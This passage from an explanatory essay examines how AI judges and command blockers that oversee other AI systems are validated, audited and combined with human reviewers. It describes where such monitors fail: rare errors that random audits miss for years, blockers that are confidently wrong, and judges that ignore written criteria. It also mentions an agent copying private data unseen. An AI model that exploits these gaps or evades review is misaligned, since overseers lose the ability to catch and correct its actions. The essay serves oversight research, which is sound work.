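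Four of the 27 models agreed with the experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other. Han and colleagues aren't sure whether this means the models are more reliable or oversimplify. A good judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other, because human labels contain mistakes. Suppose that people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. Two people then agree 82% of the time (both right 81%, both wrong 1%), while a perfect judge agrees with each of them 90% of the time. A judge that agreed with a person 85% of the time would do so more often than another person would, even though the score would look mediocre.

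People often disagree far more than that. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.5 points apart on average, on a scale from 0 to 18. No judge could match all of those graders, so a fixed target such as 90% agreement makes little sense.

### Swapping one person for the model

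Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed comparing the model with the people it would replace. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the model. The test then has four steps:

1. Set one person aside.
2. For each item, check whether the model or that person agrees with more of the remaining people. A tie counts as a win for both.
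3. Test whether the model's share of wins is higher than the person's share minus a margin. The suggested margin is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for each person, with a stricter statistical threshold to allow for the repeated tests. The model passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose the model does better on 8 of 100 items, the person does better on 12, and they tie on 80. Counting ties as wins for both, the model's share of wins is 0.88 and the person's is 0.92. The model easily passes the test with a margin of 0.2 but fails with a margin of 0.1, because a gap this small would appear about 9% of the time even if the true gap were 0.1, and the test allows at most 5%.

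Experts get the largest margin because they cost the most to hire. That default seems backwards for safety work, since people tend to hire experts where mistakes are serious. Calderon and colleagues say, though, that the choice of margin should also depend on how serious mistakes would be.

The test also works poorly when some answers are rare. In one dataset, experts gave 89% of summaries the top mark for consistency, and a judge that gave every summary the top mark would have passed. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items with rare labels. But if only one command in a sample of 100 is dangerous, that command gets half the total weight. By their formula, the effective sample size is then only about four.

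The original test requires the same people to label every item, which rules out many real datasets. A successor, which Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) present in *ALTRA-TEST*, dropped this requirement in November. The computer draws a random sample of items, and for each item it picks three human labels. It then makes a second panel by swapping one of the three for the model's label. For both panels it calculates Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, measures agreement beyond chance but can handle more than two raters. It repeats all this 300 times with new samples. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the rounds, the mixed panel's agreement is higher than

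human agreement − 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If agreement among the people is 0.60, agreement in the mixed panel has to stay above 0.56, and if it is 0.90, above 0.89. The test is more lenient where people disagree more, and where they hardly agree, even random labels can pass. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

They tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With one standard prompt, 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairs passed (35.3%). With the best prompt for each judge, 95 passed (47.3%), though that figure is slightly inflated because each judge got several tries at the same items. The task mattered more than the model. Every judge passed at identifying the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion. About 100 items were often enough, with a median of 111 among judges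 that passed with 300.

The test seems to pick the right models. In simulations with 200 items, it accepted 98% of the models that were more accurate than the people and less than 5% of those that were less accurate. One of the real datasets, a set of pictures, came with correct answers. On that dataset, the test accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

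But a model passes by agreeing with the people, so the test can't detect mistakes that they all share. A model can also pass overall but fail for one group. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, only one of the four passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

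### Passing on the wrong cases

Nagl and colleagues used the 2025 test on AI judges that grade German law exams. Five reviewers graded 45 answers, with three reviewers per answer. People had written a third of the answers alone and a third with AI help, and AI had written the rest. One version of the test compared how close the model and the reviewers came to the grade given by the person who wrote the exam question. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded against three of the five reviewers on human-written answers, which is a pass, but against none on AI-written answers. All six judges they tried did worse on AI-written answers.

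The samples were very small. Each reviewer had graded between 7 and 21 answers, far fewer than the recommended 50 to 100, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's 60% success rate runs from 15% to 95%. There were also fewer AI-written answers, which makes the test harder to pass. But the judge's correlation with the reviewers' average grade also fell, from 0.76 on human-written answers to 0.64 on AI-written ones. Most learned overseers judge the work of AI systems, so their developers may learn little from testing them on human work.

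AI judges can also look better than they are because they agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to analyze free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three AI judges rated its analyses, and three senior law students rated 60 of them under the same instructions. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the students, but each AI judge's correlation with the students' average rating was only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI judges were consistent with a pattern that models share, and not with human judgment.

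The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time on a five-point scale, but their agreement after correcting for chance was only 0.09. Nearly all the ratings were high, so chance alone would have produced most of the raw agreement. Correcting for chance exposes an overseer who approves everything, but it can also make careful raters look as if they were guessing.

It also means that the students' average was an unreliable standard. If one student's ratings have a reliability of 0.09, the standard formula for averaging gives three students a reliability of (3 × 0.09) / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. Even a perfect judge would correlate with their average at only about √0.23, or 0.48. Compared with that maximum, 0.33 is respectable and 0.16 is still poor. On conciseness, the judges agreed with each other no more than the students did (0.08 against 0.11). The students and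 the judges also gave the same ranking to the three prompts that GPT-5.4 had used. Judges like these may be good enough for choosing a prompt, but they are not reliable enough to score a single analysis.

### Counting rare dangers

A hundred items may be enough to test a judge of restaurant reviews, but not a blocker that must almost never miss. If an overseer's miss rate is m, the probability that it catches n dangerous cases in a row is

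(1 − m)^n

An overseer that misses 1% of dangerous cases has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of catching 300 in a row. So if an overseer catches all 300, a tester can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 dangerous cases without a miss. As a rule of thumb, when there are no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is three divided by the number of cases. A single miss raises the number of cases needed for the 1% limit from 300 to about 475. Even if Anthropic's classifier had caught all 52 real dangerous actions in its test, the result would have shown only that its miss rate was below about 6%.

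Dangerous cases are as hard to collect for testing as for training. If one command in 100 is dangerous and each label takes ten seconds, finding 300 dangerous commands takes about 83 hours of labeling, and finding 3,000 takes 833. Testers can write dangerous cases themselves, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did, but the result then applies only to the kinds of danger they thought of. The cases also need to vary, because catching 300 versions of the same file deletion is very weak evidence that the overseer would catch a dangerous database command.

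Auditing a sample of the commands the overseer approved is easier, but a clean audit is weak evidence unless the sample is large. Suppose again that 1% of commands are dangerous, and that a person checks 300 random approvals and finds nothing wrong. The person can conclude that fewer than about 1% of approvals are dangerous. But if the overseer approved everything, 1% of its approvals would be dangerous, so the audit barely rules out an overseer that misses every danger. It takes about 3,000 clean approvals to show that the overseer misses fewer than one in ten dangerous commands.

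An auditor can save time by checking more of the cases the overseer almost blocked, as long as some checks stay random, like Christiano's coin flips.

### Correcting a model with a few human ratings

If the goal is to measure how often something happens, a flawed model can still save human work. *Prediction-powered inference* is a method that uses a small number of human ratings to correct a large number of model ratings. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a simple version:

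corrected rate = model's rate on all cases − model's average error on the cases that people checked

Suppose a model flags 8% of 10,000 chatbot answers as harmful, and people check a random 500 of them. The model flagged 45 of those 500 (9%), but people find only 30 harmful (6%). The model therefore overstates the rate by 3 points, and subtracting these from 8% gives a corrected rate of 5%. The human sample alone would have given 6%, but the model flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full set, which suggests that the sample contains more harmful answers than usual. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the corrected estimate is unbiased even if the model is biased. If the model's ratings are weighted correctly, the estimate is also at least as precise as one from the human ratings alone.

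Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, works out how many human reviews this saves. The formula simplifies to

1/n* = R²/N + (1 − R²)/n

where n is the number of human reviews, N is the number of model ratings, and n* is the number of human reviews that would be equally precise without the model. R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings predict. With an R² of 0.70, 65 human reviews and 2,000 model ratings are as good as 200 human reviews. Adding more model ratings hardly helps, because the number of human reviews can never fall below 200 × (1 − 0.70), or 60.

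That minimum depends heavily on the judge. A correlation of 0.76, as on the human-written law exams, gives an R² of 0.58 and a minimum of about 85 reviews. The best correlation in the human-rights study, 0.33, gives an R² of 0.11 and a minimum of 178, so the model would save few reviews.

A judge can also be good at one part of a task and bad at another. Kim cites a study in which agreement between experts and a model ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. It then makes sense to spend more human time where the model predicts people badly. In Kim's example, a model rates two groups of 500 items, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The plan with the fewest human reviews that still matches 200 human reviews uses 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, or 94 in total. Spreading the reviews evenly would take only slightly more, about 101.

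Another approach measures the judge's two error rates and works backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978:

true accuracy = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here p is the share of answers the judge marks correct, q₁ is the share of correct answers it accepts, and q₀ is the share of wrong answers it rejects. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If a chatbot is right 50% of the time, the judge marks 60% of its answers correct, and the formula corrects this to (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. If another chatbot is right 90% of the time, the judge marks 84% of its answers correct. Without the correction, the gap between the two chatbots would appear to be 24 points instead of 40.

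This correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, but the law exams suggest that they may not. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using error rates measured on one AI system to correct the scores of another, and adds that weak judges make the corrected scores unstable. For example, if q₀ + q₁ − 1 is only 0.2, a one-point error in p becomes a five-point error in the result.

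When failures are rare, adding a judge can be worse than relying on people alone. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to test whether an AI system's failure rate is below a chosen limit, and shows that the judge helps only if its error rates are low enough. Suppose the limit is 1% and the judge flags 90% of failures and 5% of good outputs. It will flag 5.85% of outputs from a system that fails 1% of the time, and 5% from a system that never fails. To tell these systems apart, people need a precise estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate. If they measure it on 1,000 good outputs, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, which is larger than the difference between the two systems. But if people checked 1,000 of the system's own outputs and found no failures, that alone would show a failure rate below about 0.3%.

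All of these methods correct averages. They can improve an estimate of how often an AI system does harm, but they can't identify which approvals were wrong or help a blocker decide whether to allow a particular command.

### Better than whom?

Beating the average human can be easy. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the paid testers caught only 14%. Both replacement tests set a similar bar, because they measure whether the model is about as good as a typical annotator. That bar is fair for a company whose current overseers are typical annotators.

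An average can also mislead when people differ a lot. Calderon and colleagues give the example of an exam on which three people score 80, 80 and 20, and a model scores 70. The model beats the human average of 60 but only one of the three people. If the person who scored 20 would never have done the job, the model should be compared with the other two.

An attentive expert is a better standard where a mistake could do serious harm. For cases when only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues also describe a version of their test that measures whether the model or a less qualified person comes closer to the expert's labels. This takes far less of the expert's time than judging everything. However, it treats the expert as always right, even though experts' standards can shift as they see more cases.

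Real outcomes avoid this problem where they exist. Calderon and colleagues then replace the human labels with the correct answers and set the margin to zero, because a model should get no allowance when the claim is that it outperforms people. But outcomes can mislead too. GPT-5.4 predicted the human-rights court's rulings correctly in 77–82% of cases, depending on the prompt. The court had found a violation in 77% of them, so always predicting a violation would have been right about as often. The students' ratings of how comprehensive the analyses were had almost no correlation with whether they reached the right ruling (0.08), so someone who chose a model by its predictions would have learned almost nothing about its legal reasoning.

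The right comparison for a learned overseer depends on what is at stake. For example, a company that lets an agent change its production database needs to know how many dangerous commands the overseer misses, and whether its own database administrator would have caught them.

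## What happens in situations the human overseers never judged?

In 1954, Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose data Goldberg later used, imagined a formula that gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema on a particular night. Then his doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in a sample of past evenings. Anyone sensible would now ignore it, since even a person who has never met this exact case can see at once that the professor is unlikely to go.

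Meehl accepted that people should overrule a formula in such cases, but thought they were rare. Anyone can check whether a leg is broken, and a broken leg nearly always keeps people at home. A clinician's feeling that a particular patient is different is usually much less reliable.

Overruling a good formula is often a mistake. Suppose a formula for a yes-or-no question is right 90% of the time, and a person overrules it in 100 cases. In 20 of these, the person has found a real broken leg, a fact that makes the formula wrong. In the other 80, the formula is right as often as usual, so it is right in 72 and the person is right in 8. The person then gets 28 of the 100 right, and the formula would have got 72. Overruling improves accuracy only if about 44 or more of the 100 broken legs are real.

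Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm when deciding on bail. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so some judges had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

Letting a person block commands that a classifier would approve can be worthwhile even if most of their suspicions are wrong, because a needless interruption does little harm.

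### Three kinds of new situation

A learned overseer can receive an unfamiliar input, such as the part of the screen where the Road Runner agent died in a new way, or a familiar input that now has different consequences. For example, a command to empty a folder may be harmless for years until someone starts storing customers' orders there. People may also change their standards, so that a decision they once approved is now wrong even though the input and its consequences are the same.

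An overseer's past judgments can determine the score for some unfamiliar cases, and Lang and Forré (2025) work out when in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume that a person notices certain features of a case and adds up how good or bad each one is. Suppose an overseer has scored only commands that both deleted files and disrupted a colleague's work, and has given each one −6. The deletion might account for all, none or part of the −6, so a new command that deletes files without disrupting anybody could deserve any score from −6 to 0. More labels of the same kind wouldn't narrow that range, but one label for a command with only one of the two features would determine the score.

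A case can look new and still be covered if people have already judged enough different combinations of its features. Lang and Forré's result requires knowing which features people care about, and they acknowledge that nobody has a list of them. They suggest that large general models might already represent most of these features.

When a familiar input has new consequences, its features may not reveal them. Running the command in isolation first, as Caper does, can expose some of them, but others take days to appear. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed eight people for two weeks as they asked chatbots about topics such as travel and shopping. Participants rated a conversation when it ended. If a browser extension later detected a related event, such as an email confirming a booking, it asked them whether they would now rate the conversation differently.

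Participants gave second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most, and most of the changes in trust were downward. They said this was because they had checked the answers elsewhere or looked at their options again. The study is very small, and the change in trust was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045), so it is weak evidence of how often people change their minds. But it illustrates a limit of reward models, since a model trained on immediate ratings learns what people think before they find out how things went.

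### Standards that change during the judging

People can also revise their standards while labeling. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners experienced with language models to use a tool called EvalGen. A model had picked out well-known people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets and described each one. The practitioners graded its answers with a thumbs up or thumbs down and chose criteria, and EvalGen built automatic checks to match their grades.

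Five of the nine practitioners changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift". They added criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad answers, and reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another practitioner wasn't sure whether the model should be allowed to list "Nike" when the tweet contained only the hashtag #Nike, and said "it's hard to know until you see it".

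People need criteria to grade answers, but they have to grade answers to discover their criteria. Because those criteria can change during grading, consistency is a less reliable sign of good labels. One participant twice gave an answer a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. A model fitted to those labels would learn a standard that the person had already given up.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle with more grading time, though participants had at most 40 minutes. The criteria changed in response to the particular answers people saw, and a new model would produce different answers, which could change the criteria again. They compare this with courts, which keep refining their standards as new cases arrive.

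Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, found the same drift among five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services. Participants wrote criteria for a chatbot's answers before seeing any, then revised them after reading three. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling only after an answer had recommended them.

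But some of the changes made the criteria more like the AI's answers. Experts whose first criteria were about nutrition or teaching asked for bulleted lists and encouragement after reading answers that included them. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is partly overfitting, where people fit their standards too closely to the few examples they have seen. People may therefore revise a standard because they are better informed or just because they are used to what the AI produces, and the labels alone don't show which.

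Developers can at least make revision easier. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), 16 people tried building up test cases and written instructions together. Twelve agreed that this clarified their policy decisions, compared with six for a more conventional method. These are the participants' impressions, so they don't show that the resulting policies were better.

Changing standards are easy to confuse with the inconsistency that bootstrapping removes. For *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. They included one idea both times without telling the researchers. The two ratings of this idea had a reliability of only 0.59, where 1 is perfect. A single researcher's score would have had to change by more than 4.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10 to be confidently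 distinguished from noise.

Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues fitted an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the AI-generated ideas in the first round, but the improvement disappeared after correcting for a 0.44-point rise in the score of the idea repeated unchanged in both rounds. The evidence for a general shift in ratings is weak, since the 0.44-point rise could be chance, and the corrected result is also compatible with a real gain of up to 0.45 points.

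In the study, people showed no clear change in how much weight they gave to originality, clarity and other qualities. This is encouraging for anyone modeling a judge, at least over a few weeks, because a simple model learns those weights. Repeating some cases in every round of labeling would help show whether the AI has improved or the raters have become more generous.

### When to pass a case on

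A learned overseer doesn't have to decide every new case itself. It can defer, which means passing the case to a person. Let p be the probability that its own decision is wrong, L the cost of a wrong decision, and r the cost of a review. Deciding alone costs p × L on average. If the reviewer is always right, deferring costs r. The overseer should therefore defer when

p × L > r, or equivalently p > r/L

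If an error costs $1,000 and a human review costs $5, the learned overseer should ask a human whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5/1,000, or 0.5%. An overseer that is 99% sure has a 1% chance of being wrong, so it should still ask.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If the reviewer is wrong with probability h, the expected loss from deferring is r + h × L, and the limit rises to h + r/L. If the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time, the overseer should defer only when its own chance of error is above 2.5%. A reviewer who approves nearly everything will miss most dangerous commands, so deferring those commands to them helps little.

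A blocker's two possible errors usually do different amounts of harm. Suppose we assign a loss of 1,000 to approving a dangerous command, 20 to blocking a harmless one, and 5 to a perfectly reliable human review. If q is the probability that the command is dangerous, the expected loss is 1,000q for approving and 20(1 − q) for blocking. Approving has the lowest expected loss when q is below 0.5%, and blocking does when q is above 75%. Commands between those thresholds should go to a person. A blocker that sent commands for review only when q was about 50% would send far too few.

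The rule depends on the overseer's estimate of its own chance of error, which is least reliable in new situations. Suppose the blocker gives an unfamiliar command a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, but the real chance is 20%. The blocker approves the command because it estimates an expected loss of 1 from approving, compared with 5 for a review, but the real expected loss from approving is 200.

Testing the estimates beforehand may not reveal the problem. Suppose the blocker gives each of 10,000 commands a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and about 10 of them are, so its estimates look accurate. Adding one dangerous command of a new kind raises the rate only to about 0.11%. Disagreement among several models can reveal some unfamiliar cases, but not mistakes that all the models make.

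Deferral also works better if it depends on who will receive the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel called this "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). Their model learns from the past decisions of the person it works with, so it can decide an uncertain case itself if that person tends to get such cases wrong.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, turned this into a simple change to an ordinary classifier. They added "defer" to the list of possible answers. For each training example, the loss is

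−ln P(correct answer) − k × ln P(defer)

where k is 1 if the human got that example right and 0 otherwise. So training always makes the correct answer more likely, and it also makes "defer" more likely when the human was right. Suppose that, among commands of a certain type, 70% are harmless and 30% are dangerous, and that the human judges 80% of them correctly. With enough data, the classifier's probabilities end up in the proportions 70 : 30 : 80, or about 39% for "approve", 17% for "block" and 44% for "defer". It defers because the human is right more often than its own best answer would be.

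This training needs examples for which developers know both the right answer and what the human decided. They have neither for a new kind of case, so using the classifier there requires assuming that the human's strengths and the classifier's are the same as in the cases it was trained on.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

Bridgers and colleagues argue that people and AI could oversee better together because they make different mistakes. They suggest combining the two through hybridization, which chooses between a human and an AI judgment, or rater assistance, which uses AI to help a person judge.

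Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested both on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid raters and used the most common answer among three raters. Without help, people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. The published figures imply this breakdown:

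| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time. People also complemented Sonnet better than another AI model did. Mistakes were less correlated between people and a model (0.41) than between Sonnet and Gemini (0.60). The researchers deliberately chose questions that AI models often get wrong, so the 12.7% doesn't measure how often people could correct an AI in ordinary work.

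In practice, hybridization gained almost nothing. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, and reported the selection rule that did best on the test questions for each, which should inflate the results. Even so, the combined answers were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone.

One reason is that confidence is a poor guide to who is right. For a randomly chosen pair of Sonnet's answers, one correct and one wrong, its stated confidence is higher for the correct answer 73% of the time. The figure is 68% for Gemini's confidence and 64% for agreement among the human raters. Rules that use confidence also tend to keep confidently wrong answers away from human reviewers, a weakness they share with deferral.

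With AI assistance, raters corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. In one version, they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short explanation. In the other, Gemini divided the question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with its suggestions. With Gemini's help, the corresponding fall was from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters improved on questions that the models got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

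The pattern also held for dangerous plans. Raters recognized 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans on their own, but only 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the assistance caused the differences.

Other kinds of help may work better. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work on fact-checking in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence but not the AI's verdict. Asking people for their own judgment before showing them any advice might also help. Either approach would give the reviewer a better chance of noticing a broken leg that the AI missed.

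### How long a random audit takes

Random audits, like those in Christiano's counterfactual loop, can catch a learned overseer that is confidently wrong. But if audits are rare, a new kind of error can go unnoticed for years.

Suppose that a learned overseer makes a million decisions a day and that people audit a random 0.001% of them, or 10 a day. A new kind of error starts to appear in one decision in 10,000, so the overseer makes it 100 times a day. Each audit has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding an instance, and people will need 10,000 audits on average to find the first. At 10 a day, that takes

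10,000 / 10 = 1,000 days

By then, the overseer will have made the error about 100,000 times. The search also has a 5% chance of taking more than 3,000 days, or about eight years. These estimates assume that the auditor recognizes the error on seeing it. An auditor who notices only half the instances would need twice as long.

If people audit a share c of decisions, the overseer makes a new error about 1/c times on average before they see it. The number of decisions per day and the frequency of the error affect only how long this takes, not the count. So auditing one decision in 100,000 may be acceptable for an error that wastes a few seconds, but not for one that deletes a database.

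Auditors can shorten the wait by concentrating on suspicious cases. Suppose that some measure of unfamiliarity flags 1% of decisions, or 10,000 a day, and that half of the new errors are among them. One flagged decision in 200 then contains the error, so 10 audits a day will find it in 20 days on average. But the same method will never find an error that looks ordinary. Dividing the audits between flagged and random cases is a compromise:

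| Audits per day | Half of the errors are flagged | None of the errors is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 random | 1,000 days | 1,000 days |
| 10 flagged | 20 days | Never |
| 5 flagged, 5 random | 39 days | 2,000 days |

Giving up half of the random audits doubles the time it takes to find an error that looks ordinary, but cuts the time by about 96% for an error that the measure can detect. The split is probably worthwhile if the measure works at all.

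EvalGen uses a form of targeted sampling. It estimates how likely each answer is to be bad, uses these estimates to choose which answers the user grades next, and updates the estimates after every grade. Shankar and colleagues compared the whole tool with a fully automatic one, so their results don't show how much the sampling alone helped.

A user's report or a visible failure can reveal a new error long before an audit does. Audits matter most for errors that have no visible effect, such as an agent copying private data somewhere it shouldn't.

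### People who rarely judge

Audits and deferral both rely on people who can still judge well. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that working with AI agents gradually weakens this ability. Their argument extends Bainbridge's argument about plant operators to people who supervise AI.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite evidence that experts rely too much on AI when they are slightly outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language. If so, people may be worst at catching an AI's mistakes in the situations where developers still rely on them to do it.

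Their paper argues for a position, and much of the evidence it reviews concerns people who use AI to do their work, rather than people who audit ten decisions a day with plenty of time for each. But ten audits a day may not give auditors enough practice at catching dangerous approvals. If one approval in 100 is dangerous, an auditor will see one about every ten days and will otherwise practice approving. Adding planted dangerous cases would give auditors more practice and show whether they are still paying attention, although, like Bainbridge's simulators, it couldn't prepare them for the unforeseen.

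Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organizations rotate overseers, teach them to recognize fatigue and protect their skills. They also want developers to build in pauses where a decision needs careful thought. These measures use up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

### Do general models handle new cases better?

Much of the evidence about failures in new situations comes from narrow models such as the 2017 blocker. A large language model has been trained on text about broken legs, shared folders and angry colleagues, so it may be able to predict how an overseer would judge a case that no overseer has seen. For instance, GPT-6 Astra rescued many failing robots in the study by Shen and colleagues without training on their tasks.

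General models can also follow new standards that people write down. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) gave four small models either a short rubric or the full guideline that human raters had used to score a shop's chatbot. All four agreed more closely with people about toxicity when given the full guideline. For one model, agreement beyond chance rose from −0.40 to 0.76.

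The improvement is less impressive than it looks. A negative score means the model did worse than chance, and at least one of the four models had partly inverted the scale. When the researchers reversed its scores, agreement rose from −0.54 to 0.39 even without the guideline. For bias and personalization, the guideline helped some models and harmed others.

Other tests suggest that AI judges' verdicts may depend little on the written standard. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,000 medical conversations in which the researchers reversed the meaning of each criterion but left the chatbot's answer unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdict every time, but the verdict stayed the same in 83.2% of pairs in tests with Gemma and 67.8% in tests with Llama. A small language model rewrote the criteria, and some of the reversals may have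 been faulty even though the researchers checked them by hand, but it seems unlikely that this explains most of such a large effect.

General models can also approve work too readily. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs and then judged one another's feedback. Most accepted more than 96% of the good feedback but caught less than 25% of the bad. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, also did poorly.

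When Szymanski and colleagues asked five language models to write criteria, the models mostly repeated what was in the question or the answers they had just read. Unlike the experts, they didn't add criteria in response to errors and omissions. The researchers gave them only simple instructions, and more careful prompting might have helped.

These tests used models that were small or are now old, and today's best models would probably do better. None of the results shows that general models can't handle new cases. But even a stronger model needs the relevant facts. When predicting whether someone will go to the cinema, it may be able to account for a broken leg and still be wrong because its input doesn't mention the leg. Likewise, it can't apply a standard that people adopted last week unless the standard is in its input or it can look it up.

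Developers could test part of this with little effort by changing one rule in a blocker's instructions, rerunning the same commands and checking whether the right verdicts change. The test would be especially useful for blockers like Claude Code's classifier, because users and companies can edit its rules and presumably expect their edits to work.

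## Who answers for a decision when the overseer is a model?

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, was one of the assessors who read the school's roughly 2,000 applications a year and decided who should get an interview. To reduce this tedious work and make the process more consistent, he studied how the assessors chose and wrote a program with rules that reproduced their choices. Lowry and Macpherson's *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that by 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the assessors' gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

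The program gave lower scores to women and to applicants with non-European names, whatever their academic record. A non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, and women lost three points on average. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the surname and place of birth. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Burke and Collier, reported this to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin. About 70% of the people interviewed got an offer, so at that rate 60 missed interviews would mean about 42 lost offers a year.

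The assessors had been making the same choices before the program existed, and Lowry and Macpherson stress that it added no new bias. Its high correlation with the panel did not show that it was fair, since a program without the bias would have matched the panel less well. But writing the bias into rules also made it provable. Biased assessors can explain each rejection separately, whereas investigators could read in the program how many points it counted against an applicant for their name. St George's had a higher share of students with non-European names (12%) than some other schools, such as Westminster Medical School (5%). These figures prove little without knowing who applied, but other schools may well have discriminated as much and left no evidence.

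Today's learned overseers are harder to interpret, because a neural network has no line of code that subtracts 15 points. Investigators could still change the names on 2,000 applications, run them again and count the verdicts that change. That would be much harder with human assessors, who might remember the first round.

### What answering for a decision involves

Someone who answers for a decision gives reasons for it, lets people challenge it, takes the blame if it was wrong, and can change how similar cases are decided. A model can help with some of this.

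A model overseer can keep better records of its reasons than most people do, and apply the same rule to everyone. But the reasons a language model writes down may have little to do with its verdict, since some AI judges usually keep their verdicts even when someone reverses the criteria. People's stated reasons can be unreliable too. The assessors at St George's probably would not have listed a foreign surname among theirs. Changing the suspect fact, such as the surname, and asking again is a better test than reading the explanation, and it is easier to do with a model. Someone with authority over admissions also has to justify the rule itself, or drop it, if an applicant asks why place of birth should count.

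A challenge needs someone who can reverse the decision and will consider facts that the first decision missed. A model can recheck a case in seconds, but with the same information it will probably make the same mistake. People can only challenge decisions they know about. A programmer sees when a blocker stops a command, and can rephrase the request or run the command by hand. If the blocker wrongly allows a command, the victim may be a colleague whose branch disappears or a customer whose data leaks, and neither knows that a model approved it. BEUC, a European consumer organization, makes the related point in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't contest unfair credit and insurance decisions if they don't know how an algorithm reached them.

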